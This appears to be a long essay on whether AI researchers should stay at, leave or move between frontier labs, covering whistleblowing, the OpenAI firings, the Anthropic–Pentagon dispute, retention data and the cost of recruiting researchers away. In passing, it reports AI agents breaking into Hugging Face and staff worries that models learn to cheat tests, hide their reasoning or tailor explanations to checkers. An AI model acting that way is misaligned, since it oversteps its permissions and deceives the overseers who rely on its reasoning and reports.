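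Finally, an insider can raise an alarm that outsiders can't. Evan Hubinger did something like this in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. Hubinger publicly agreed while still leading the company's alignment science, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. Because Hubinger had not left, Anthropic could hardly dismiss the warning as a former employee's grievance.

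### The case for leaving

Critics of lab jobs doubt that whistleblowing will work when it matters. Labs fear leaks, so they are likely to keep the most sensitive information for senior staff, and a new recruit may never see the evidence. Someone who does see it can probably blow the whistle only once, because the lab can move them away from sensitive research even if the law stops it from firing them. A sensible whistleblower therefore waits for the right moment, and may wait too long. There may also be no right moment, since danger can build up gradually and what seems obvious to a researcher may not convince a minister or a journalist.

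The last of these doubts looks weaker than it once did. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face alarmed many people who had never read a technical paper. But METR is an outside body, and Coxon has described its report as a shock. He worked at Anthropic at the time and had not known how serious things were at OpenAI.

Another argument is that lab staff gradually lose the judgement they would need to use their position well. They earn a great deal, often partly in shares, and many get more if they stay longer. 80,000 Hours says this leads some people to stay longer than they think they should. Staff members' colleagues are mostly honest, but they are a biased sample of opinion because they chose to work there. New recruits also tend to assume that they will change the company more than it changes them, which can't be true of all of them.

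High pay may not do much to keep researchers from seeing the danger, since more than 1,300 well-paid people signed the July letter. It probably does more to inflate a researcher's estimate of how much good they do by staying, which is hard to check and tempting to exaggerate.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, took these worries seriously but still joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide how its Claude models should behave. He had already published his views on AI risk, so he and others can check whether those views drift. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably afford to leave even if his shares lost their value. Anthropic agreed that he needed its approval only for writing about his own work there, and he said that he would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. These are good precautions, but few people who join a lab have already done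 seven years of paid research on AI risk, as he had.

When researchers at a lab change their minds about AI risk, they may have learned something rather than grown comfortable, though outsiders can't easily tell which. Buck and Anders know lab employees whose views on misalignment shifted moderately once they saw how companies train models, and others who learned little that changed their minds.

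Some critics go further and say that working at a lab is simply wrong. One capabilities researcher at Anthropic replies that taking such a job usually breaks no moral rule, because most people who take one don't believe it does harm. This researcher believes the work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but sees about a 25 percent chance that it is a horrible mistake. Opponents answer that ignorance is a poor excuse for people who have heard the arguments and whose chief executives admit the danger. The researcher grants that many lab staff may be guilty of something like negligence, but objects to calling them evil.

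The reply is a fair defence against the charge of wickedness, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to stay, because a job that raises the risk of catastrophe does so whatever the person doing it believes. It also doesn't apply to researchers who already think their work is harmful. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for those researchers to refuse the work, even if someone else will do it instead.

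### The three firings at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had tried to change the company from within. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They wanted labs to preserve this because it lets people see what a model is doing. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.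 Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigators looking for the source suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who was helping METR, and asked to see the three employees' messages to him. Some of the employees had set their chats on Signal, a messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI fired all three.

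OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and was unrelated to raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying it actively encourages critical debate about safety.

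The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account and deny leaking anything, as does Greenblatt. Korbak says a manager told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI really fired him for his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once, and that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

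OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the three were between 27 and 32, and at least two of them had joined within the past two years or so, yet their concerns reached the board and top executives. That counts against the claim that only senior people can be heard. But they were doing the work that is supposed to justify staying, and their employer chose when it ended. Someone who plans to stay until the critical moment has to allow for being forced out before then.

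The firings may also have silenced people who kept their jobs. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, a count of worried staff overstates their influence, because 11 worried employees who keep quiet have no more effect on decisions than none. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent investigators. OpenAI had not done so by late October, when it disclosed a pilot that placed researchers from METR and Redwood Research inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings.

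### The November reports from inside the labs

Some staff still talked about their concerns. In November Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for a report on disputes inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff worried that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, but others wanted to stop training new models altogether. They also disagreed about whether to keep such models for internal use.

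Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back releases even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company promised to stop training, and it isn't clear that the staff's complaints caused the new requirements.

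The episode is still good evidence for the value of insiders. These models were not public, so people who had resigned in the summer could not have described them. The sources also warned the public without giving up their jobs, an option that critics of the alarm plan tend to overlook. Because two dozen of them told a similar story, their warning was harder to dismiss than one person's would have been.

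However, outsiders cannot question an anonymous source or judge how typical the source's views are. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Speaking publicly would expose them to the risk they avoided by staying anonymous.

### Safety staff and capabilities staff

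When a safety researcher leaves, the lab goes on building more powerful models at nearly the same speed, with less safety work and one fewer critic. The case for leaving has to be that the safety work itself does harm, which it sometimes might. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an alignment technique that also helped turn models into popular products. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

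The loss also depends on how many like-minded colleagues remain. In the example of the five-person review, the first ten worried people at a lab raise the chance of having at least one in the room from zero to 42 percent. Going from 20 to 30 raises it only from 68 to 84 percent. A safety researcher who leaves Anthropic, which employs many others, therefore causes a smaller loss than one who leaves a company that has only a few and cares little about safety. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already have too much of the field's talent. Outside evaluators and government institutes need such people too, and if Buck's estimate is right, a well-connected researcher who moves there gives up some compute and a couple of months' knowledge.

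Capabilities researchers who fear catastrophe are in a harder position, because by their own account their daily work brings it closer. 80,000 Hours suggests as a rule of thumb avoiding jobs whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI. It considers scaling up models the worst in this respect, and fine-tuning after the main training run less serious. That distinction is less useful now, because teaching models to reason by reinforcement learning also comes after the main run, and Buck and Anders call it very important for capabilities.

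A junior capabilities researcher with no say in decisions has little reason to stay. Their resignation would barely reduce the influence that worried staff have over the lab, although it wouldn't slow the lab much either. Both effects are larger for senior people. In the earlier example, one of ten people who choose a lab's experiments could slow it by about 15 days a year by resigning. To do as much good by staying, that person would have to raise the chance of a month-long halt in training that year by 50 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of anyone. If a six-month halt is realistic, about eight points would be enough. Senior researchers who stay to influence the lab should be able to say which decision they hope to change and when they expect the lab to make it.

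## Does moving to another AI company reduce risk?

Some researchers who leave a lab over safety go to a rival that they think is more careful. They give up little by moving, because the rival also has chips, interesting work and plenty of money. But they still work on frontier AI, so a campaigner can't count the move as a success on the grounds that it makes researchers scarcer. It reduces risk only if the second lab uses their skills better than the first did.

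### Two labs and 50 researchers

Suppose labs A and B each have 1,000 equally good researchers, and 50 leave A. If they join B, the field loses no researchers and B's staff becomes 10.5 percent larger than A's. If they leave the field, it loses 2.5 percent of its researchers and B's staff becomes 5.3 percent larger than A's.

| What happens | Staff at A | Staff at B | Whole field | B's lead in staff |
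|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | none |
| 50 join B | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 10.5% |
| 50 leave the field | 950 | 1,000 | 1,950 | 5.3% |
| 50 join B and A hires 50 outsiders | 1,000 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 5% |

In the last row, A fills its vacancies from outside frontier AI, so the field ends up larger than before anyone moved. This is realistic. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, lists Anthropic's main sources of recruits as Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, in that order. Google and Meta train frontier models, but an engineer from Stripe, a payments company, is probably new to that work.

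If A does not replace the 50 who join B, the exponent of 0.4 used earlier implies that A slows by about 2 percent and B speeds up by about 2 percent, or roughly a week a year each. The effect on when dangerous AI arrives depends on which lab was ahead. The most advanced models come a little later if it was A, at least until B overtakes, and sooner if it was B. A researcher who joins a safety-minded lab that already leads the field therefore speeds up the development of the most advanced models.

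If the labs started level, B would be about two weeks ahead after a year. B could then stop for two weeks to test its models without falling behind A. If B never stops, its lead is useful only to the extent that B works more carefully than A while going at full speed.

The labs' reactions could easily cancel the gain. Suppose a catastrophe is 10 percent likely if A builds superintelligence first and 8 percent likely if B does, and each has an even chance of being first. The overall risk is 9 percent. If the 50 researchers raise B's chance of being first to 55 percent, the risk falls to 8.9 percent. But A's managers may respond to a stronger B by cutting their own tests short, and B's managers may then do the same. If this adds more than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk at both labs, the move increases the overall risk. If B's risk were only 5 percent, the gain would be a quarter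 of a point.

Those probabilities are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any figures. Moving researchers between labs changes which lab leads. This reduces risk if the lab they join is safer than the one they leave, by enough to outweigh any added risk from speeding up the race.

### The founding of Anthropic

The best-known case is Anthropic, which Dario Amodei founded in early 2021 with six former colleagues after leaving his job as OpenAI's vice president of research at the end of 2020. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements about AI safety. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* describes a clash between Amodei and Sam Altman over "safety and other issues". The second account is probably more accurate, since few people start a company for a single reason.

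The founders were critics of OpenAI's approach to safety, but they also included some of the people there who knew best how to build large language models. Amodei had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of the others had worked on GPT-3. OpenAI still released ChatGPT within two years of losing them. Their departure may have delayed ChatGPT, but it plainly didn't cripple the company.

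Anthropic, the company they built, has mattered far more. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes the figures from the company's stock market filing. By mid-2026 it had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Some of those people and some of that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, but it is hard to believe that none of it added to the race.

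Defenders of Anthropic argue that somebody was going to build these systems, and that a safety-minded company can influence how others build them only if its own models are among the best. They say that governments consult such a company and rivals have to respond to its policies. Their usual example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which rivals followed with their own.

Anthropic's legal structure is meant to keep it from putting profit first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other questions. Anthropic also tries to hire people who share its aims. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of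 Employees Millionaires* relays a report that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its shares became worthless.

Critics answer that the founders added a competitor, so OpenAI and Google now have to keep ahead of a third very capable lab, and each has less time to test a model before a rival releases a better one. The filing gives this argument some support. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI, and it won't slow its research alone. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

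How bad Anthropic's founding looks depends on what its seven founders would otherwise have done. The critics have a strong case if the founders would have gone into universities or government, because OpenAI would have lost the same people and no new lab would have appeared. Their case is weaker if the founders would have stayed, because seven unhappy people at OpenAI might have changed very little. OpenAI would have had both their skills and their objections, so it might have gone faster or been more careful, and no one can know which.

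Others who left have since founded companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, supported Altman's removal in 2023, resigned after Altman returned, and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, left on good terms and founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with about 20 former OpenAI employees. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion before it had released a product, and Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion. So a well-known researcher who leaves a lab can quickly attract new money to frontier AI, whatever their reason for leaving.

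People who leave AI labs for start-ups don't always stay there. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, went to Meta in June 2025. Two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026). A campaign that counted Zoph and Metz as departures from OpenAI would have had to remove them from its count within about 18 months.

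### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, a dispute with the Pentagon tested how Anthropic, a safety-minded lab, would act when its principles could cost it money. Anthropic was then the only AI company cleared to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract from July 2025. It wanted to forbid the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes", with no exceptions.

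Anthropic refused. In late February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign firms. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reports that Altman had told his staff that afternoon that the government was willing to include OpenAI's red lines in the contract. Those red lines ruled out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, much as Anthropic's had.

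It is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal made a difference. The Pentagon had a replacement the same day, so the refusal did not keep frontier AI off the Pentagon's classified networks, and it showed that a lab can be as replaceable as an engineer. But Altman asked for nearly the same limits and publicly urged the government to offer them to every AI company, as one would expect if Anthropic's stand had set a standard.

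Much depends on whether the limits in OpenAI's contract are as strict as those Anthropic wanted. OpenAI claimed its limits were stronger because it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards, and because the contract relied on existing American law. But relying on existing law is also the weak point, since Anthropic had wanted to rule out some uses that the law might allow. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

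Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned on March 7. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". In a later post she called it "a governance concern first and foremost". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026), Altman had admitted that the Pentagon deal was "definitely rushed". OpenAI responded to the resignation by defending the agreement and promising to keep discussing it with employees and others.

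Far more people protested without leaving. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, then filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the affair by March 10.

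One named resignation and 900 signatures do not amount to a mass departure. Others may have left quietly or decided to leave months later, and an outsider would have trouble telling them from people who left for better pay. Kalinowski's case is weak evidence about the race, because she built robots and consumer hardware rather than language models, and she objected to military use rather than loss of control.

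Anthropic seems to have come out of the dispute fairly well. According to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store within days, and in August a federal court ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation. If a principled refusal attracts customers and recruits, the lab can refuse more often, and it also becomes a stronger competitor.

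### How many people move between labs

The most widely quoted figures on staff movements come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles and other data. It measured how many employees were still at a company two years after joining and, for engineers, how many the company hired compared with how many it lost. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* gives the figures for engineers.

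| Company | Still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic's 80 percent retention after two years means that about 11 percent of staff leave each year, and OpenAI's 67 percent means that about 18 percent do. That difference is real, but the two-point difference between Anthropic and DeepMind could easily be due to chance, given how few people Anthropic employed in its first years.

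SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one (Fortune, 2025). These ratios don't show how many people moved. Eight people moving one way and one the other gives the same ratio as 800 and 100. The ratios can also reflect the sizes of the labs. If a lab of 4,000 and a lab of 1,000 each lose 1 percent of their staff to the other, 40 people go one way and ten the other, even though staff at both are equally likely to move. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

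The hiring figures are more discouraging for a campaign. OpenAI lost eight engineers to Anthropic for every one it gained from there, yet it still hired more than two engineers for every one who left. Engineers moving to a safer rival changed which lab grew faster, but both labs still grew.

All these figures are getting old. The 80 percent retention rate covers people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Even if nobody had left since the end of 2024, more than four-fifths of the current staff would have joined after that date, and hardly any of them have been there for two years. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the typical employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).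 Fast hiring is enough to explain such a short tenure, so it isn't evidence that people are leaving. But with so many new staff, the old retention rate is weak evidence about the company today. The next edition of the report, from SignalFire (2026), has no new figures for retention or for moves between labs.

The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind join Anthropic, and names Jeff Dean as one of them. Its introduction makes a much larger claim, that half of DeepMind's talent is "quietly walking across the street". If DeepMind still loses about 12 percent of its people a year, as the 2025 retention figure implies, then a quarter of the leavers is about 3 percent of the staff. That would be a serious loss if it included many people like Dean, but it would not be a mass departure. The one-quarter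 figure comes from a business newsletter and needs confirmation from another source.

Amodei explained why people stay at Anthropic in a summer 2025 episode of the *Big Technology Podcast*, according to Mint and TechRepublic. Meta was then offering some researchers enormous sums. He said Anthropic would not match those offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, and that some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". In his view, Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which money can't buy. Journalists print SignalFire's retention percentages beside these remarks, but those figures don't show why anyone stayed.

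Money could explain much of this. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion in September, so an employee's shares roughly tripled in value in the months around that interview. By June 2026 the staff's options were worth about $98 billion on paper, but nearly half of that was in options they could not yet exercise. Employees who left would usually give up the options they had not yet earned. At least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, did go to Meta, where both had worked before.

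It is hard to tell whether mission or money motivates employees when both favor the same choice, but that may soon change. The Free Press Journal relays a report that Amodei worries about keeping employees who care about the mission once large sums are at stake, and his company's stock market listing will let many of them sell shares.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Some of the people who chose Anthropic for its mission have since changed their minds about the company. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. Like Jacob Coxon, he had helped to make models more powerful. He quit in about August 2026. In November, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed (Zarkesh, 2026).

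His argument begins with the belief that people who understand the risks of AI should be the ones to build it. He once shared this belief and still thinks it was sincere. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic. A safety measure that would make the company lose its lead starts to look harmful, because a less careful lab would take its place. Each compromise is then easy to defend, and the people who make it can feel they are acting responsibly.

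Zarkesh believes Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He believes it also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

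The belief also affects how Anthropic sees its rivals. If OpenAI were reasonably trustworthy, much of the justification for racing it would disappear, so people at Anthropic have a reason to keep distrusting it. Zarkesh counts himself among them. He found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and says he didn't recognise how much he had been rationalising until he left. He worries that this distrust of rivals and of China will get in the way of any agreement to slow down together.

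He still credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and making more people aware of the dangers. He also lists recent sacrifices that it made alone. It let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

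The letter is good evidence of how people inside Anthropic reason, since Zarkesh describes his own thinking and had little to gain from criticising the company. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has accelerated AI overall. He says that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward, that Chinese companies learned from its models' answers, and that OpenAI and Google felt more pressure to compete. All of this is plausible, but whether Anthropic accelerated AI depends on how fast the others would have gone without it, which he doesn't estimate.

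A convenient belief can still be true, and Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals. Zarkesh formed his present view over three months of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who have their own reasons to doubt Anthropic. But his argument does show that the staff's confidence in Anthropic is very weak evidence that it is more careful, because they would probably feel confident whether or not it was.

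A researcher who moves to a safer lab faces the same problem, because they left the old lab wanting the new one to win and will find it hard to support a decision that lets the old one catch up. But in the two-lab example, that decision is what makes B's two-week lead worth having. Anthropic's delay of its pretraining run was such a decision. Before joining, a researcher could ask how long the delay lasted, what the company did with the time, and whether it would do the same again with a rival close behind.

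## What would it take to recruit researchers into other work?

Someone who wants researchers to leave frontier AI altogether, rather than move to a rival lab, has to find them other work.

### A plan to recruit everyone

A behavioural scientist proposed the most ambitious plan of this kind on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. The plan was to recruit all capabilities researchers into safety research until somebody solved alignment. Recruiters would talk to them one at a time and learn which arguments worked. Newcomers would get mentors and later mentor others. Fellowships, retreats and good conferences would make the change attractive, and researchers abroad would get help to immigrate.

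The author admitted that money might eventually stop working, because the companies that employ the best teams are rich and keen on capabilities research. The plan therefore relied on prestige. Oil companies pay well but few people admire them, and the author hoped that safety research could similarly become more prestigious than capabilities research. But oil companies still find engineers, so the comparison isn't very encouraging.

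One critic thought the plan hopeless because there are too many researchers. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019, and there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, including engineers. A supporter replied that fewer than 1,000 people were pushing general capabilities forward. They are the right group to count for a campaign aimed at delay, but they also have the best jobs to give up. The critic also said that several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk without changing their minds.

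The same critic's more interesting objection was that almost all the benefit of moving researchers from capabilities to safety comes from the extra safety work, which a recruiter could get from physicists or new graduates, who cost much less. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 500 safety researchers, and that research has logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. Moving 100 people from capabilities to safety cuts capabilities research by 1 percent and increases safety research by 20 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in safety is about 18 times the loss in capabilities.

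The objection holds if the 100 researchers are typical. If they supplied 30 percent of all capabilities research, the loss to capabilities research would be about twice the gain in safety. Recruiting from the labs rather than elsewhere therefore makes the most sense for a small number of very productive people.

### What keeps researchers where they are

Base salaries for staff software engineers at Anthropic run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal. Shares are usually worth more than the salary. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker, which Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, calls the highest figure for any technology start-up in history. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, puts it at 34 times what other large technology companies typically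 paid before they went public.

Employees receive these shares in stages, a process called vesting, and usually lose any unvested shares when they leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. The sums grew when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its staff then held shares and options worth about $232 billion at the offer price, or $44 million each on average, according to IBTimes' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that as many as 2,800 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, more cautiously estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested equity.

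The part of this money that has vested makes it easier for employees to leave. By the end of September Anthropic's staff had paper gains of $119 billion on their options, and about $73 billion of that had vested. The other $46 billion, nearly $9 million per employee, is a reason to stay. Most employees can sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. Someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to work for a charity, so a recruiter may no longer need to match their pay.

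OpenAI used to make new employees wait six months before any of their equity vested. It dropped this rule in 2025 because it was competing hard for staff, so new employees now lose less if they leave early.

Some of what a lab offers is difficult to buy elsewhere at any price. A researcher who designs very large training runs needs tens of thousands of chips, which no charity has. Such a researcher may also be reluctant to leave colleagues who understand the work, particularly if no one else at the new organisation has trained a large model.

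Visas can matter more than pay to foreign researchers. Someone on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Changing employers can also set back an application for permanent residence. The forum plan's offer of immigration help could persuade some people whom money would not, and hiring lawyers would cost far less than replacing researchers' shares.

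Contracts are a smaller obstacle. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor. English courts enforce reasonable ones, which can bind Google DeepMind's London staff, but a safety charity rarely counts as a competitor. Confidentiality agreements are a bigger problem, because a researcher who knows how a lab trains its models cannot simply publish a paper on the method's flaws.

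### The offers of 2025

Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million to recruit AI researchers to the new laboratory it set up in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making large offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. 宁 (2026) gives all three accounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on AI pay for the Chinese site Huxiu.

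Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators. OpenAI responded with one-off bonuses for staff who stayed, some worth millions. Meta's offers therefore also raised the cost of recruiting the people who remained.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion if he earned the top bonuses and Meta's shares did very well. He joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, and in September 2026 he told colleagues that he was leaving. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and an assistant.

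Two of his co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, have moved even more often. After returning to OpenAI in January 2026, they left again in August, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta, according to *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The same report describes Jeff Dean leaving Google to found a start-up with three colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with The Business Index's claim that he joined Anthropic.

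宁 cites figures showing that Meta as a whole hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Some of the 785 may have been dismissed rather than tempted away, but very high pay clearly doesn't keep everyone. This helps a campaign less than it seems to, because other labs and investors compete for the researchers who are most ready to move, so getting them to leave Meta is easier than recruiting them into other work.

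宁 argues that companies set researchers' pay according to what they would lose if a rival hired them. Training a frontier model can cost over $100 million, and a researcher who improves the training method may save tens of millions in computing costs. A lab can therefore make money on a salary that would use up a charity's whole budget. Pay also depends on how much cash the companies have. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and researchers' pay could fall if that spending fell. A fund might do better to save its money for a crash, although the labs would probably be slowing down by then anyway.

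### The cost of matching pay for 100 researchers

Suppose a fund wants to hire 100 lab researchers for four years without cutting their pay. Each earns a salary of $600,000, the middle of Anthropic's range, and $1.5 million a year in shares, the OpenAI average. That is $2.1 million a year each, or $210 million a year for all 100, and $840 million over four years.

Other assumptions give quite different totals.

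| What the fund pays | Per researcher, four years | For 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of $600,000 and $1.5m a year in place of shares | $8.4m | $840m |
| Salary of $600,000 and $8.7m once, for unvested Anthropic options | $11.1m | $1.1bn |
| As in the first row, but ten stars get $100m each | $17.6m on average | $1.8bn |
| Salary of $300,000 and nothing else | $1.2m | $120m |

None of these totals includes chips, offices or support staff. The first is probably too low for researchers, because OpenAI's average covers all its employees. The second spreads Anthropic's unvested options evenly over its staff, although some people hold far more than others, and it leaves out other unvested shares. The last row assumes that researchers accept a large pay cut, either because the arguments have convinced them or because they are already rich. It costs a seventh as much as the first, so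 persuading researchers would save a great deal of money, even for a fund that could afford to recruit them without persuasion.

The labs can also raise their offers. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Mowshowitz, and raised another $81 billion when it went public. It could match the fund's offer to all 100 researchers for four years with less than 1 percent of that money, and they would then keep building models at higher pay.

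Suppose the 100 researchers did leave, and that they had supplied a tenth of one lab's research. If the lab made up for 80 percent of their contribution, it would lose 2 percent of its research labour. With the exponent of 0.4 used earlier, its progress would slow by about 0.8 percent, or three days a year. At $210 million a year, the fund would pay roughly $70 million for each day of delay, though it would also get 100 people's safety work.

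Few donors could pay for this. Some of the richest candidates are Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have each pledged 80 percent of their equity in the company to philanthropy. IBTimes UK notes that the pledges are revocable and not legally binding. A co-founder who paid researchers to leave Anthropic would also reduce the value of their own remaining equity.

### Finding them something useful to do

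A fund that could pay 100 researchers might still struggle to place them. The forum plan's author had heard of many talented people who wanted to enter safety research but had to wait for a mentor. The supporter who put the number of key capabilities researchers below 1,000 also recalled that one training programme had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants, and that another had accepted 40 of 200 and rejected at least one very good applicant. These numbers are old and came from memory, but they suggest the field was short of experienced people rather than recruits.

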